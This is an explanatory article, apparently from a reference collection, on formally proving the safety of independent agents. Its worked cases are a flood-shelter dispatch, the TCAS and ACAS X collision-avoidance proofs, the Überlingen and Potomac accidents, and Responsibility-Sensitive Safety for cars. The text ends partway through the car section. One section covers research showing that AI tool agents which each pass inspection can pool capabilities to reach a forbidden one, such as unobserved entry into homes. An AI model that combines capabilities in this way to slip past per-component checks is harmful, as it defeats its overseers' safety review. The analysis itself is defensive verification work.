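# Can independent agents' decisions be formally guaranteed to keep the public safe?

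## What a guarantee about the whole system is

Many systems that the public depends on are decentralised, meaning that nobody has all the information or makes all the decisions. Pilots, cars, power plants and computer programs each choose their own actions based on the information they have, and the result for everyone else depends on the combination of those choices. Two aircraft can each make a reasonable turn and still collide. In formal verification, a branch of computer science, practitioners describe such a system mathematically, state exactly what must or must not happen, and prove that this requirement follows from the description.

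Testing cannot replace the proof, because there are too many cases. Three agents that each take ten steps can interleave those steps in more than five trillion orders, and a single bad order can cause an accident. In *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, the Turing Award winner Leslie Lamport (2024) recalls that he started writing programs with several simultaneous processes in 1973 and quickly learned how easy it was to get them wrong. In *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, Lamport (2025) points out that such a program can run correctly for years and then fail often after a small change to the hardware or to other software on the same machine. He therefore counts a program as correct only if every possible execution of it has the required properties.

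### The terms

An agent is anything that chooses its own actions based on what it can observe, such as a relay that disconnects a power line when it measures too much current. The global state is the condition of the whole system at one moment, including what no single agent can see. For three ambulances, it consists of all three positions and every radio message in transit. A specification is an exact statement of what the system must or must not do, such as that no two trains ever occupy the same stretch of track.

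The rule about the trains is a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as the ambulance getting through. A collision shows at a definite moment that the safety property has been violated, whereas an ambulance that has not arrived yet may still arrive. Liveness alone is therefore a weak requirement in an emergency, but adding a deadline turns it into a safety property. For example, "the ambulance arrives within eight minutes" is violated if eight minutes pass without an ambulance. Safety properties alone are also a weak requirement because, as the software newsletter Computer Things observes, a system that does nothing satisfies all of them.

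Most proofs of safety rest on an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every permitted step preserves, so it always holds. On a single-track railway with one physical token, "at most one driver has the token" is an invariant because every handover preserves it. Lamport uses the example of Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which repeatedly subtracts the smaller from the larger. From 12 and 16 it goes to 12 and 4, then 8 and 4, then 4 and 4. Every pair has the same greatest common divisor, 4, which is why the final answer is right. With an invariant, the prover checks each kind of step once and can ignore the trillions of orders in which steps might occur. With several agents, the prover must also check that no agent's step breaks a condition on which the proof for another agent depends. Lamport uses the usual term for this, interference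 freedom.

A worst-case guarantee covers every behaviour the assumptions allow, without using probabilities. For example, a train's doors might be guaranteed to stay shut above walking pace whatever buttons the passengers press. A probabilistic guarantee puts a limit on how often the system fails, given a model of how often things go wrong. If each of a hospital's two generators fails to start in one power cut out of a thousand, and the failures are independent, both fail in one power cut out of a million.

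### Five kinds of assumption

A formal guarantee is a theorem of the form "if these assumptions hold, the system meets this specification". No useful version comes without the "if". Even Euclid's method gives a wrong answer, as Lamport remarks, if the operating system can change the two numbers halfway through. The assumptions fall into five kinds:

1. The physical model: braking distances, the capacity of a power line, the number of beds in a shelter.
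2. The other agents' behaviour: who else is acting in the system, and which rules they keep.
3. Communication: which messages arrive, how late, and whether their content is intact.
4. Faults: how many parts may fail at once, and whether they fail independently. If the two hospital generators share a fuel tank, and the fuel is bad in one power cut out of ten thousand, the true rate of double failure is at least a hundred times the calculated one. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.
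5. The specification itself: that the formal statement captures what people actually want.

The fifth kind of error is the hardest to notice, because the theorem is still true and the system behaves exactly as its designers proved it would.

### Three dispatchers and sixty places

A flood drives people out of a town. One shelter has 60 free places, and three dispatch agents, each responsible for one district, send people there by bus. Each agent checks the number of free places and sends a group only if it fits. At noon, all three see 60 free places and each sends 40 people. Each decision is sound given what the agent knew, since 40 is less than 60. Yet 120 people arrive, and half of them have no place.

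If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the numbers of people the three agents have sent, the specification "never overfull" is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 60. Each agent controls one term of the sum and relies on a count that leaves out the people already on other agents' buses. Checking the count more often reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, as long as another agent can act between the check and the departure.

Databases have the same problem. Two withdrawals can together overdraw a bank account even if the balance would cover either one alone. *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)* (Bailis, Fekete and colleagues, 2014) shows that operations can run without coordination and still preserve an invariant exactly when the results of separate, individually valid actions always merge into a valid state. Otherwise, the agents must coordinate or risk breaking the invariant. The dispatchers'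 rule does not meet this condition, because two valid results of 40 merge into 80.

Bailis and colleagues measured how much coordination slows a system down. Computers in Virginia and Oregon that must agree on every change can make about 12 conflicting changes a second, and computers at eight sites around the world can make only about two. Two a second would be plenty for a shelter, but if the network breaks apart during a flood, operations that have to coordinate may stall for as long as the break lasts.

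A fixed quota of 20 people in total per agent avoids this. Each agent's total starts at 0, and the agent sends a group only if its total stays at or below 20 afterwards. No other agent can change that total, so x₁, x₂ and x₃ never exceed 20, and their sum never exceeds 60. The proof doesn't depend on messages, a clock or the order of events, so it holds even if every radio mast is down. The quota is an example of a local certificate, a test that each agent can pass on its own and that guarantees the whole system is safe if every agent passes.

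The quotas can waste places when demand is uneven. Suppose the districts have 50, 5 and 5 people to house. All 60 would fit, but the quotas let only 20, 5 and 5 go, so 30 places stay empty while 30 people remain in the flood. Quotas of 50, 5 and 5 would satisfy the same proof, but choosing them would require knowing the demand in advance. Agents can also transfer quota during the flood, provided that the agent giving up places lowers its quota before the other raises its own. If the message between them is lost, some places go unused, but the shelter never overfills. Communication therefore helps the agents use more of the shelter, but safety does not depend on it.

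*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) shows this loss in its smallest case. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is that both choose 1. The team gains most when the first agent chooses 1 and the second chooses 0. If each agent may take only actions that are safe whatever the other does, both must always choose 0, which leaves only one of the three safe outcomes. If the second agent is instead obliged always to choose 0, the first can safely choose 1, and the best outcome is available again. This gain depends on the added assumption that the second agent will meet its obligation.

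The shelter proof has its own assumptions, and each can break:

- The flood takes half the shelter. Sixty people arrive for 30 places, although every agent has kept its quota.
- A fourth dispatcher, from the next town, starts using the shelter with a quota of 20. Eighty people arrive for 60 places.
- One of the three agents ignores its quota and sends 40. Again 80 arrive.

Designers can build in a margin against such failures. Suppose that a faulty agent can send at most 40 people. Quotas of 10 then protect the shelter against any one faulty agent, since 10 + 10 + 40 = 60, but they leave 30 places empty whenever all three agents work properly. The same quotas also cover the loss of half the shelter, though not both failures at once, and not two faulty agents, which would bring the total to 90. If all three agents run the same software and a bad update deletes the quota, that one mistake makes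 all three faulty and brings back the original 120 arrivals.

### When safe parts make an unsafe whole

The shelter is an instance of a general pattern, which *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) formalizes for AI systems that combine many tools. Spera describes each agent by the set of capabilities it has, and the world by rules of the form "whoever has all of these capabilities can also obtain that one". Applying the rules until they add nothing new gives the set's closure, which contains every capability the agent can ever reach. An agent is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability. Spera proves that two agents that are each safe can be unsafe together.

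Its smallest counterexample has three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden, and one rule: u₁ and u₂ together give f. An agent with only u₁ or only u₂ cannot gain any other capability, so each is safe alone, and an inspector who examines them one at a time will pass both. Together, the two agents have both u₁ and u₂, so they can reach f. In an evacuated town, u₁ might be the list of empty homes, u₂ the ability to open electronic locks, and f unobserved entry into those homes.

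Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is slight, and security engineers have long studied how combined permissions give an intruder more access than any single permission does. The application to AI agents is new, and there is some evidence that the situation is common. Of 900 recorded tasks from two public benchmarks of tool-using AI, 42.6 per cent contained at least one step that needed several capabilities at once, though most of these joint dependencies lead to nothing forbidden.

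Spera concludes that checking components separately can never suffice as a general method. The theorem is that some pair of safe agents is unsafe together. Other combinations can still be shown to be safe, and the same paper provides a way to do so. A group is unsafe exactly when its pooled capabilities include one of the minimal unsafe sets, the smallest combinations that lead to something forbidden. For a given group, computing the closure once determines whether it is safe, in time proportional to the size of the rulebook. If every rule needs only a single capability, safe agents are always safe together, because pooling their capabilities cannot produce anything new. Listing all the minimal unsafe sets in advance is hard, because their number can grow exponentially with the number of capabilities. If a forbidden capability needs ten ingredients, and each ingredient can come from either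 of two tools, there are more than a thousand such sets.

In these terms, "agent 1 sends 40 people" is a capability, and so are the matching decisions of the other two agents. Any two of them overfill the shelter, which gives three minimal unsafe sets. The quota works by removing all three capabilities, which is a blunt remedy. Spera's model records only what agents can do, so a pair that could jointly cause harm counts as unsafe even if each agent's program provably never uses its half. Proofs that account for what agents will do need a different method.

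### Assume-guarantee reasoning

*Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) credits assume-guarantee reasoning to the computer scientist Amir Pnueli. Each component has an assumption about its surroundings and a guarantee about its own behaviour that holds as long as the assumption does. In an example from *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), an AI agent that handles refunds assumes that another service supplies valid authorisation data, and guarantees refunds only within the authorised limit. In the usual formal definition, a component meets such a contract if each of its behaviours either satisfies the guarantee or occurs where the assumption is false. The contract therefore puts no limit on refunds if the authorisation data are invalid.

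*Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) gives the simplest rule for joining two components. If component M₁ has property P whenever its surroundings satisfy A, and component M₂ satisfies A with no assumption of its own, then M₁ and M₂ together have property P. The argument isn't circular, because M₂ satisfies A without relying on M₁. The shelter is an even easier case, since every agent can keep its own total at 20 whatever the others do.

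Agents in traffic or on a power grid usually depend on each other, which can make the argument circular. Suppose two cars drive side by side, and the designer of each has proved "my car stays in its lane as long as the other one does". Together, these proofs don't guarantee that both cars stay in their lanes. If both swerve at the same instant, both statements are still true, because the assumption in each has failed.

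Lamport uses two components to show when this circular reasoning is sound. Each component holds a number, initially 0, and keeps replacing it with a copy of the other's. Each has the property "my number is always 0" if the other does, and it is correct to conclude that both numbers stay at 0, because neither can change before the other does. Each also has the property "my number eventually becomes 1" if the other does, but here the same reasoning fails, because both numbers stay at 0 forever. Two drivers at a narrow bridge are stuck in the same way if each waits for the other to go first.

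Circular assumptions can support a safety property under a stricter guarantee, which requires each component to keep its property for at least one step longer than the others keep theirs. No component can then be the first to violate its property, and simultaneous violations are also impossible. Circular assumptions are not enough for liveness, where at least one component must make progress without waiting for the rest. Adalat and colleagues deal with circular assumptions by checking all the agents' obligations together before any agent may rely on another's. They use the result to build shields, which are programs that block a learning agent's unsafe actions.

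Contracts of this kind also keep verification manageable. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of verification for agents built on large language models, describes how the computing time grows with the number of agents. For a single agent, a computer can check standard properties in time that grows moderately with the size of the model. For several agents running at once, every known method can need exponential time. No algorithm can determine in every case what a group of agents can bring about when its members remember the past but cannot see each other's internal state. Proofs are still possible for particular systems, especially those designed with contracts in mind.

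### From public safety to a specification

All these methods start from a specification, and "public safety" is too vague to be one. A proof needs a statement that is either true or false for every possible course of events, so someone must decide which harms count, to whom, and by what time. "The shelter is never overfull" is such a statement, but it would also be true if the shelter stayed empty while people were stranded on a rooftop. Adding "everyone gets a place" makes the specification impossible to meet when more than 60 people need one, so the town must also decide who waits. A car that stops whenever its software cannot determine what to do obeys a rule against collisions but can still block a street, as driverless taxis did in San Francisco during the December 2025 power cut.

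Meaning can also be lost between the public goal and the individual agent. Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, trace unexpected group behaviour to designers splitting a global specification into one for each agent. The pieces usually only approximate the whole, so every agent can meet its own specification while the system fails. In one of their simulations, two agents must reach targets on opposite sides of a narrow passage, and each has planned its route without considering the other. Translation into formal language adds further errors. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, language models from 2025 or earlier translated plain descriptions of planning problems into formal ones. The results were grammatically valid in 96.1 per cent of cases but had the right meaning in at most 34.2 per cent. Newer models may do much better, but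 a proof checker cannot detect the remaining errors, because it compares the system with the formula, not with what the author meant.

An emergency strains all five kinds of assumption at once, often through a single event. The flood that fills the shelter with people also damages the building, so the physical model is out of date. Volunteers and neighbouring towns start sending buses under rules that nobody has checked. The radio masts lose power. The dispatchers' computers also lose power, all in the same minute, although the failure rates in the safety case came from ordinary days, when machines broke down one at a time. If the night is freezing, the town may prefer putting 90 people in a hall meant for 60 to leaving 30 outdoors, but the agents still enforce the limit of 60.

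## Aircraft that must avoid each other within seconds: TCAS and ACAS X

Controllers and pilots resolve most conflicts between aircraft well in advance. For the ones they miss, large passenger aircraft carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided to develop in the 1970s after a series of mid-air collisions. TCAS has less than a minute to work, and two crews who may never speak to each other must make compatible manoeuvres. The FAA has since developed a successor, the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS X), and has sponsored mathematical proofs of when its advice is safe.

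### Opposite advisories

A TCAS unit sends out radio signals, and the transponder of any nearby aircraft replies with that aircraft's altitude. The unit calculates the distance from the delay of the reply, and uses a series of replies to detect whether the two aircraft are getting dangerously close. If they are, the crew first gets a traffic advisory, which warns them to look for the other aircraft, and then a resolution advisory, a command such as "climb" that the pilots carry out. Resolution advisories never involve turning, only climbing and descending. When both aircraft have the system, the two units exchange messages so that one crew gets a command to climb and the other to descend. If both units choose the same direction at once, a fixed rule based on the aircraft's identification codes determines which unit changes its choice.

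The specification is unusually clear. Two aircraft have a near mid-air collision when they are simultaneously within 500 feet (about 150 metres) of each other horizontally and 100 feet (30 metres) vertically. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) describes the forbidden zone around an aircraft as a hockey puck 1,000 feet across and 200 feet thick. The safety property is that no other aircraft ever enters it.

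Suppose two aircraft fly straight at each other at the same height, closing at 800 feet per second (about 470 knots). One pilot gets an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second) or more. The designers of ACAS X assume that a pilot following such an advisory accelerates upwards at a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity or more, so at about 8 feet per second every second. The aircraft reaches the required rate after 3.1 seconds and has gained 100 feet after 5.6 seconds. It must gain that height before the horizontal distance falls to 500 feet, so the pilot must start the climb when the aircraft are about 5,000 feet apart. The designers allow the pilot up to five seconds to react, so the advisory must come when the aircraft are about 9,000 feet apart, 11 seconds before they would meet.

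If the other pilot descends at the same rate, the vertical gap reaches 100 feet after only 3.6 seconds. If both climb in the same way, the gap stays at zero.

### How ACAS X chooses an advisory

The designers of TCAS worked from the geometry of flight paths. ACAS X is based on a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action taken. Here, these are the probabilities that the aircraft will climb, descend or turn, with or without an advisory. The model assigns a large negative score to each near mid-air collision. It also assigns a small negative score to each advisory, because pilots who get too many alarms may start to ignore them.

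Dynamic programming then works backwards through the encounter, starting with the scores of the final states, where the aircraft have either passed safely or not. For each state one step earlier, it calculates the average score that would follow from each possible advisory, then repeats this for each earlier step. If the score dropped by 1,000 points for a near collision and by one for an advisory, for example, ACAS X would issue no advisory as long as waiting raised the probability of a near collision by less than one in a thousand.

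The designers did this calculation in advance and stored the results in a table. In flight, ACAS X estimates the positions and speeds of the aircraft, interpolates between the nearest stored values, and picks the action with the highest score. It can choose among 16 ordinary advisories or report "clear of conflict", and it has a special advisory for encounters with several aircraft. Further corrections account for the ground and for coordination with other equipped aircraft. The core table has 29,212,664 interpolation regions, too many for a direct proof about each possible course of events.

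The table gives the best average result according to its model. This is weaker than a worst-case guarantee, because a rare encounter that ends badly has little effect on the average.

### Proving an advisory safe

Jeannin and colleagues first worked out where the other aircraft, the intruder, would have to be for a given advisory to be safe, then compared the answer with the table. They used a hybrid system, a mathematical model that combines discrete decisions, such as a new advisory, with continuous motion. In the model, both aircraft keep a constant horizontal course and speed, and the intruder also keeps a constant vertical speed. The pilot who receives the advisories can change vertical speed and follows each advisory within the assumed delay.

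The next step is to find the safe region for an advisory. Suppose the pilot must climb at a rate of at least u, accelerates at a or more, and starts at a lower rate v. On the lowest path that meets these conditions, the aircraft gains a height of vt + ½at² after t seconds until its climb rate reaches u, and ut − (u − v)²/(2a) after that. An intruder in level flight is in the safe region if, at every future moment, it is either more than 500 feet away horizontally or more than 100 feet below this path. Climbing harder only takes the aircraft higher, so checking this one path covers the infinitely many ways of obeying the advisory. In the head-on example, the edge of the region is at about 5,000 feet for a pilot who reacts at once. For a slower pilot, the proof covers the worst case, in which the aircraft accelerates in the wrong direction during the delay.

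The theorem has three conditions:

- The encounter starts in the safe region of the current advisory.
- ACAS X issues a new advisory only if the aircraft are in the safe region of that advisory.
- The pilot follows each advisory with at least the assumed acceleration.

If all these conditions hold, no near mid-air collision occurs, however often the advisory changes. The invariant is that the aircraft remain in the safe region. Jeannin and colleagues proved this in KeYmaera X, a computer program that checks every step of a proof about a hybrid system. They also proved that any encounter between two aircraft on straight courses can be reduced to a head-on one, which removes a dimension from the problem.

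A condition about "every future moment" is convenient in a proof but slow for a computer to check. Jeannin and colleagues therefore derived an equivalent list of inequalities that use only the current positions and speeds. Transferring the safety proof to this list took over 200 proof commands. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (Prebet and Platzer, 2026) reduced that to 16 with a method for carrying a proof over from one version of a system to another. This helps because engineers keep changing a system, and each change can invalidate the old proof.

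### Comparing the safe regions with the table

In a first comparison, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues checked 4,461,600 head-on encounters in an early version of the table, assuming that the pilot reacts at once. The advisory was provably safe in about 99 per cent of them. In 11,524 of the 44,306 that failed, the aircraft were already too close for any advisory to work. In the other 32,782, a different advisory would have been provably safe.

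*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) extended the check to all 648,591,384,375 combinations of stored values in a newer version. With a reaction time of three seconds, 2.3 per cent had a provably safe alternative that the table did not select. The other 97.7 per cent includes both combinations where the selected advisory was provably safe and those where no advisory was. The 2016 paper separates these two groups for about 196 billion combinations in which no advisory was active yet. Its counts imply that the selected advisory was provably safe in 85 to 87 per cent of these, depending on the pilot's assumed delay and acceleration. About 8 per cent had a better alternative, and 5 to 7 per cent had no provably safe advisory.

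These percentages give every stored combination the same weight, but some combinations occur far more often than others, and the designers placed the stored values closer together where encounters are more dangerous. The percentages are therefore not the probability of a safe outcome in flight.

Many of the failures occur because ACAS X is designed to avoid unnecessary alarms. It may start with a mild advisory, such as "do not climb", and strengthen it a few seconds later. Under the original theorem, such an advisory counts as a failure unless it would be safe to follow forever. Jeannin and colleagues therefore proved another theorem for advisories that a later one can still correct. By this standard, the number of cases with an overlooked safe alternative fell from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, again depending on the assumptions about the pilot.

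In some cases, the advisory itself created the danger. In one, two aircraft are 4,000 feet apart and closing at 200 feet per second, so they will pass after 20 seconds. The equipped aircraft is climbing at 33 feet per second, and the intruder is 600 feet higher and descending at 25 feet per second. If neither pilot does anything, the equipped aircraft will have climbed 660 feet when they pass and the intruder will be 100 feet above the equipped aircraft's starting height, so they will be 560 feet apart. The table's advisory is "do not climb". A pilot who obeys at once levels off after about four seconds, having climbed 68 feet, and the intruder passes 32 feet above. An advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more would have kept them at least 275 feet apart vertically.

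ACAS X might still correct itself during those 20 seconds. Its developers had already found the same behaviour in simulations and were changing the system. In a similar case, Jeannin and colleagues traced the bad advisory to an inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet, and the developers set out to improve that estimate too. The proof was useful even though it did not show that the whole system was safe. Jeannin and colleagues also discussed with the developers how to build the safe regions into ACAS X, for example by checking each advisory just before the pilot receives it and replacing it if it fails the check.

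The comparison assumes perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds, but real sensors make errors. It also covers only the stored values, while a real encounter almost always falls between them. Interpolation can then produce an advisory that is not the best at any of the neighbouring points. For this reason, Jeannin and colleagues describe their comparison as a thorough test of the table, not a verification.

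### An intruder that makes its own decisions

The pilot of a real intruder aircraft may also try to avoid the collision and choose the wrong direction. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) therefore models the encounter as a hybrid game, in which two players make independent decisions while the aircraft keep moving. The equipped aircraft wins if there is never a near mid-air collision. A winning strategy is a rule for choosing its acceleration that succeeds whatever the intruder does within the stated limits. This covers a pilot who is confused or has misunderstood the situation as well as one who is hostile.

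The game deliberately favours the intruder. Because ACAS X tracks the intruder's position and speed but not its acceleration, the pilot in the model must commit to an acceleration first, and the intruder can then change its own as often as it likes before the pilot reacts. If c is the intruder's maximum vertical acceleration, the winning strategy for a climb advisory is to accelerate upwards at g/4 + c until the aircraft is climbing fast enough relative to the intruder, and at c after that. Even if the intruder also accelerates upwards at c, the two accelerations still differ by g/4, as they did when the intruder flew straight. The old safe region therefore still works, provided that the target climb rate is also relative to the intruder.

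No such strategy can work against an intruder without limits, because an aircraft that can manoeuvre more sharply can follow every attempt to escape. The theorem therefore requires the equipped aircraft to be capable of accelerating at g/4 + c or more, where c is the intruder's maximum acceleration. If c is g/4, the pilot may need g/2, twice the minimum response that the designers of ACAS X assume for an ordinary advisory. The most general theorem, which also allows for later corrections, requires an upper limit on acceleration of more than g/4 + 2c. With the usual upper limit of g/2, it covers only intruders that accelerate at less than g/8.

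The source of c therefore matters. It could be the physical limit of the aircraft type. Cleaveland and colleagues also suggest that the two aircraft could agree on a lower limit, or that one could announce it to the other as a requirement. The limit would then be part of an assume-guarantee contract, like the rules that every road user must keep. A separate theorem covers an intruder that varies the horizontal closing speed, but not one that turns around and gives chase. It does not yet cover advisories that need a later correction.

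Cleaveland and colleagues also had to ensure that their theorem was not trivially true. In a model that permits only safe advisories, the encounter stops if no safe advisory exists, so no collision can follow. They therefore proved that any advisory the model permits leaves at least one safe advisory available later. The proofs became harder as a result, growing from 163 steps for a straight-flying intruder and a single lasting advisory to 2,782 steps for a manoeuvring intruder and successive advisories.

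### Überlingen, July 2002

All these theorems assume the pilot follows the advisory. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing courses near Überlingen in southern Germany. According to the German accident investigators' 2004 report, the controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued a climb advisory to the Tupolev and a descend advisory to the Boeing. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who repeated his instruction without knowing about the advisories. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

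At Überlingen, the two TCAS units coordinated correctly and chose opposite directions. Jeannin and colleagues point out that an earlier proof about TCAS, by Lygeros and Lynch in 1997, had assumed opposite advisories without proving that the system would produce them. That assumption held here, but a controller, whom the two-aircraft models leave out, also gave an instruction. The assumption that the crew follows the advisory failed for the Tupolev. The Boeing's crew followed theirs, but the Tupolev was also descending, rather than flying straight on or climbing. In the hybrid game, the Boeing could still have escaped by descending sufficiently faster than the Tupolev, if it had enough time and could manoeuvre more sharply. However, an ordinary advisory specifies a fixed rate of descent, not one faster than the other aircraft's.

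The investigators found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, so crews could reasonably disagree about whether to follow TCAS or the controller. In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air travel, changed its procedures to require pilots to follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction. A slide presentation by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2026) lists the same rule in current FAA guidance. The rule requires crews to do what the proofs assume, but it can't ensure that every crew will.

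Engineers also changed the software to handle cases where a crew fails to comply. TCAS version 7.1 is better at detecting that both aircraft are moving in the same vertical direction, and can then reverse the advisories. It might have told the Boeing's crew to climb while the Tupolev continued to descend. The European Union has required version 7.1 on large aircraft since December 2015.

### Washington, January 2025

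On the evening of 29 January 2025, PSA Airlines flight 5342, a regional jet, collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter shortly before landing at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) reports that the jet's TCAS functioned as designed, but that altitude limits prevented it from issuing a resolution advisory. The aircraft collided about 300 feet above the river, and TCAS issues no resolution advisories below roughly 1,000 feet above the ground. The limit exists because aircraft routinely fly close together near a runway, which would cause many false alarms, and because a command to descend could send an aircraft into the ground.

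Below that height, safety depended mainly on the airspace design, the controllers and the pilots' eyesight. According to the NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a conflict alert appeared on the controller's screen about 26 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, the controller asked the helicopter's crew if they could see the jet. The controller never warned the jet's crew about the helicopter, and the jet's crew could not hear the helicopter's transmissions because it was on a different frequency. AIN's *NTSB Probable Cause Cites FAA Lapses in DCA Midair Collision* (2026) reports that the NTSB's probable cause included the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path.

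The Washington accident did not disprove any theorem about ACAS X, because a proof about pilots who follow an advisory does not apply when there is no advisory to follow. The comparisons with the ACAS X table also leave out the adjustments it makes near the ground. The designers had, for good reasons, switched off the part of the collision avoidance system that might have prevented the accident, and the remaining protections failed together. At Überlingen, by contrast, the system was active and a crew did something the proof had excluded.

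The NTSB concluded that a better collision avoidance system could have given the jet's crew a first alert 59 seconds before the collision. The system would have used ADS-B In, which receives the position reports that other aircraft broadcast through ADS-B Out transmitters. However, an alert is weaker than a resolution advisory, because the FAA guidance that PSA Airlines had adopted requires pilots to try to see the traffic and forbids them to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. The crew would have had far more time to find the helicopter or question the controller, but there is no guarantee that they would have found it against the city lights.

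In March 2025, the FAA permanently closed the stretch of the helicopter route where the collision happened. The NTSB issued 50 recommendations in January 2026. Flying's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision* puts using ADS-B In alongside ADS-B Out at the top of the list, and notes that pilots can see other traffic this way only if that traffic is also using the technology. *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (Francis, 2026) reports that the NTSB also wants new and existing aircraft to move to ACAS X, and that the US Senate passed a bill on ADS-B In, the ROTOR Act, in December 2025. Closing the route has the most direct effect, because it keeps helicopters and landing jets apart even if nobody sees or hears a warning.

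### A guarantee for two aircraft

Both accidents involved only two aircraft, and the proofs cover only two. With a third aircraft, a manoeuvre that avoids one intruder can lead to a collision with another. Suppose one intruder approaches head-on at the same height, while a second will pass above and a third below at the same moment. Climbing avoids the first and third intruders but may lead to a collision with the second, while descending may lead to a collision with the third. ACAS X has an advisory to level off for encounters with several intruders, but the proofs and the comparisons with the table do not include it.

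Jeannin, Cleaveland and their colleagues proved a worst-case guarantee for one equipped aircraft and one intruder. The two aircraft never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same time, provided that the advisory is inside its safe region, the pilot responds as the theorem requires, the measurements are exact and the intruder stays within its stated limits.

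## Cars that all keep the same safety rule: Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The proofs for TCAS and ACAS X cover two aircraft, but a car on a motorway can have half a dozen close neighbours. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, propose a rule called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Each car can follow the rule on its own, and it prevents all collisions if every car does.

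No rule can protect a car against everything that others might do. If a car in the middle lane is surrounded and the cars around it all close in, its driver cannot prevent a crash. The only way to avoid that risk is not to drive. Human drivers rely on reasonable assumptions, for example that the car in front may brake hard but won't stop instantly. This is part of their legal duty of care, the principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. RSS is an attempt to express that duty in mathematics.

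Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also wanted a way to show that cars are safe without relying on miles driven. They estimate that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving, and argue that the public will expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Showing this on the road would take about 30 billion miles, and the test would have to start again after a change to even one line of the planning software.

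They began with five common-sense rules:

1. Stay far enough back to avoid running into the car ahead.
2. Leave other cars enough room when moving into their lane.
3. Never force your way through just because you have priority.
4. Take extra care where other road users may be hidden from view.
5. Avoid any accident that you can avoid without causing another.

They then turned these into an exact rule for each traffic situation. The rule has two parts, which Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, calls the safety condition and the proper response. The safety condition is a test that uses only current positions and speeds, and the proper response is a manoeuvre such as braking to a stop. A response that starts while the condition holds must end without a collision. A car can drive in any way while the condition holds, but must begin the response when the condition is about to fail.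 Like the safe regions for ACAS X advisories, the safety condition replaces a question about the future with one a computer can answer now.

### The following distance

On a single lane, the rear car must be able to stop in time even if the front car suddenly brakes hard. The minimum distance between them is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max),

or zero if that is negative, where:

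- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ is the response time, the longest the rear car may take to start braking.
- a is the rear car's maximum acceleration during the response time.
- b_min is the minimum deceleration at which the rear car then brakes.
- b_max is the hardest braking that the rear car has to expect from the front car.

In the worst case, the rear car accelerates throughout its response time, so it covers v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² before it brakes. It then needs (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) to stop from its higher speed. The front car travels v_f²/(2·b_max) while stopping, and the rear car can use that stretch of road too.

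Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s before it starts to brake, then needs 55.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres. The minimum distance is about 40.4 metres, or about two seconds of driving, a common rule of thumb for human drivers.

If the road is wet and the rear car can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs 73.5 metres to brake to a stop, and the minimum distance grows to about 58.8 metres. If its software still assumes 4 m/s² and keeps a distance of 40.4 metres, it hits the front car at 10.5 m/s (38 km/h). This collision doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies only to cars that brake at b_min or more. Even if the rain also reduces the front car's braking to 6 m/s², the rear car still needs a gap of 50.4 metres.

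Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define a safe sideways distance in a similar way. Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthways and sideways, so a situation counts as dangerous only when both distances are unsafe. The required response depends on which distance became unsafe last. If one car follows another in the same lane, the rear car must brake. If they are side by side, both must stop drifting towards each other. At junctions, the response also depends on who has priority, but a driver with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the junction if there is room to stop.

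### Why no cars collide if all comply

The proof is an induction over time for each pair of cars. The two cars start at a safe distance, and they can't touch without first being dangerously close. When they get dangerously close, both respond properly from that moment. The safe distance leaves enough room for them to do this without colliding, and the response ends when the distance is safe again or the cars have stopped closing in on each other. A rear car that has stopped may not set off again until the distance is safe. The same argument applies to every later dangerous moment.

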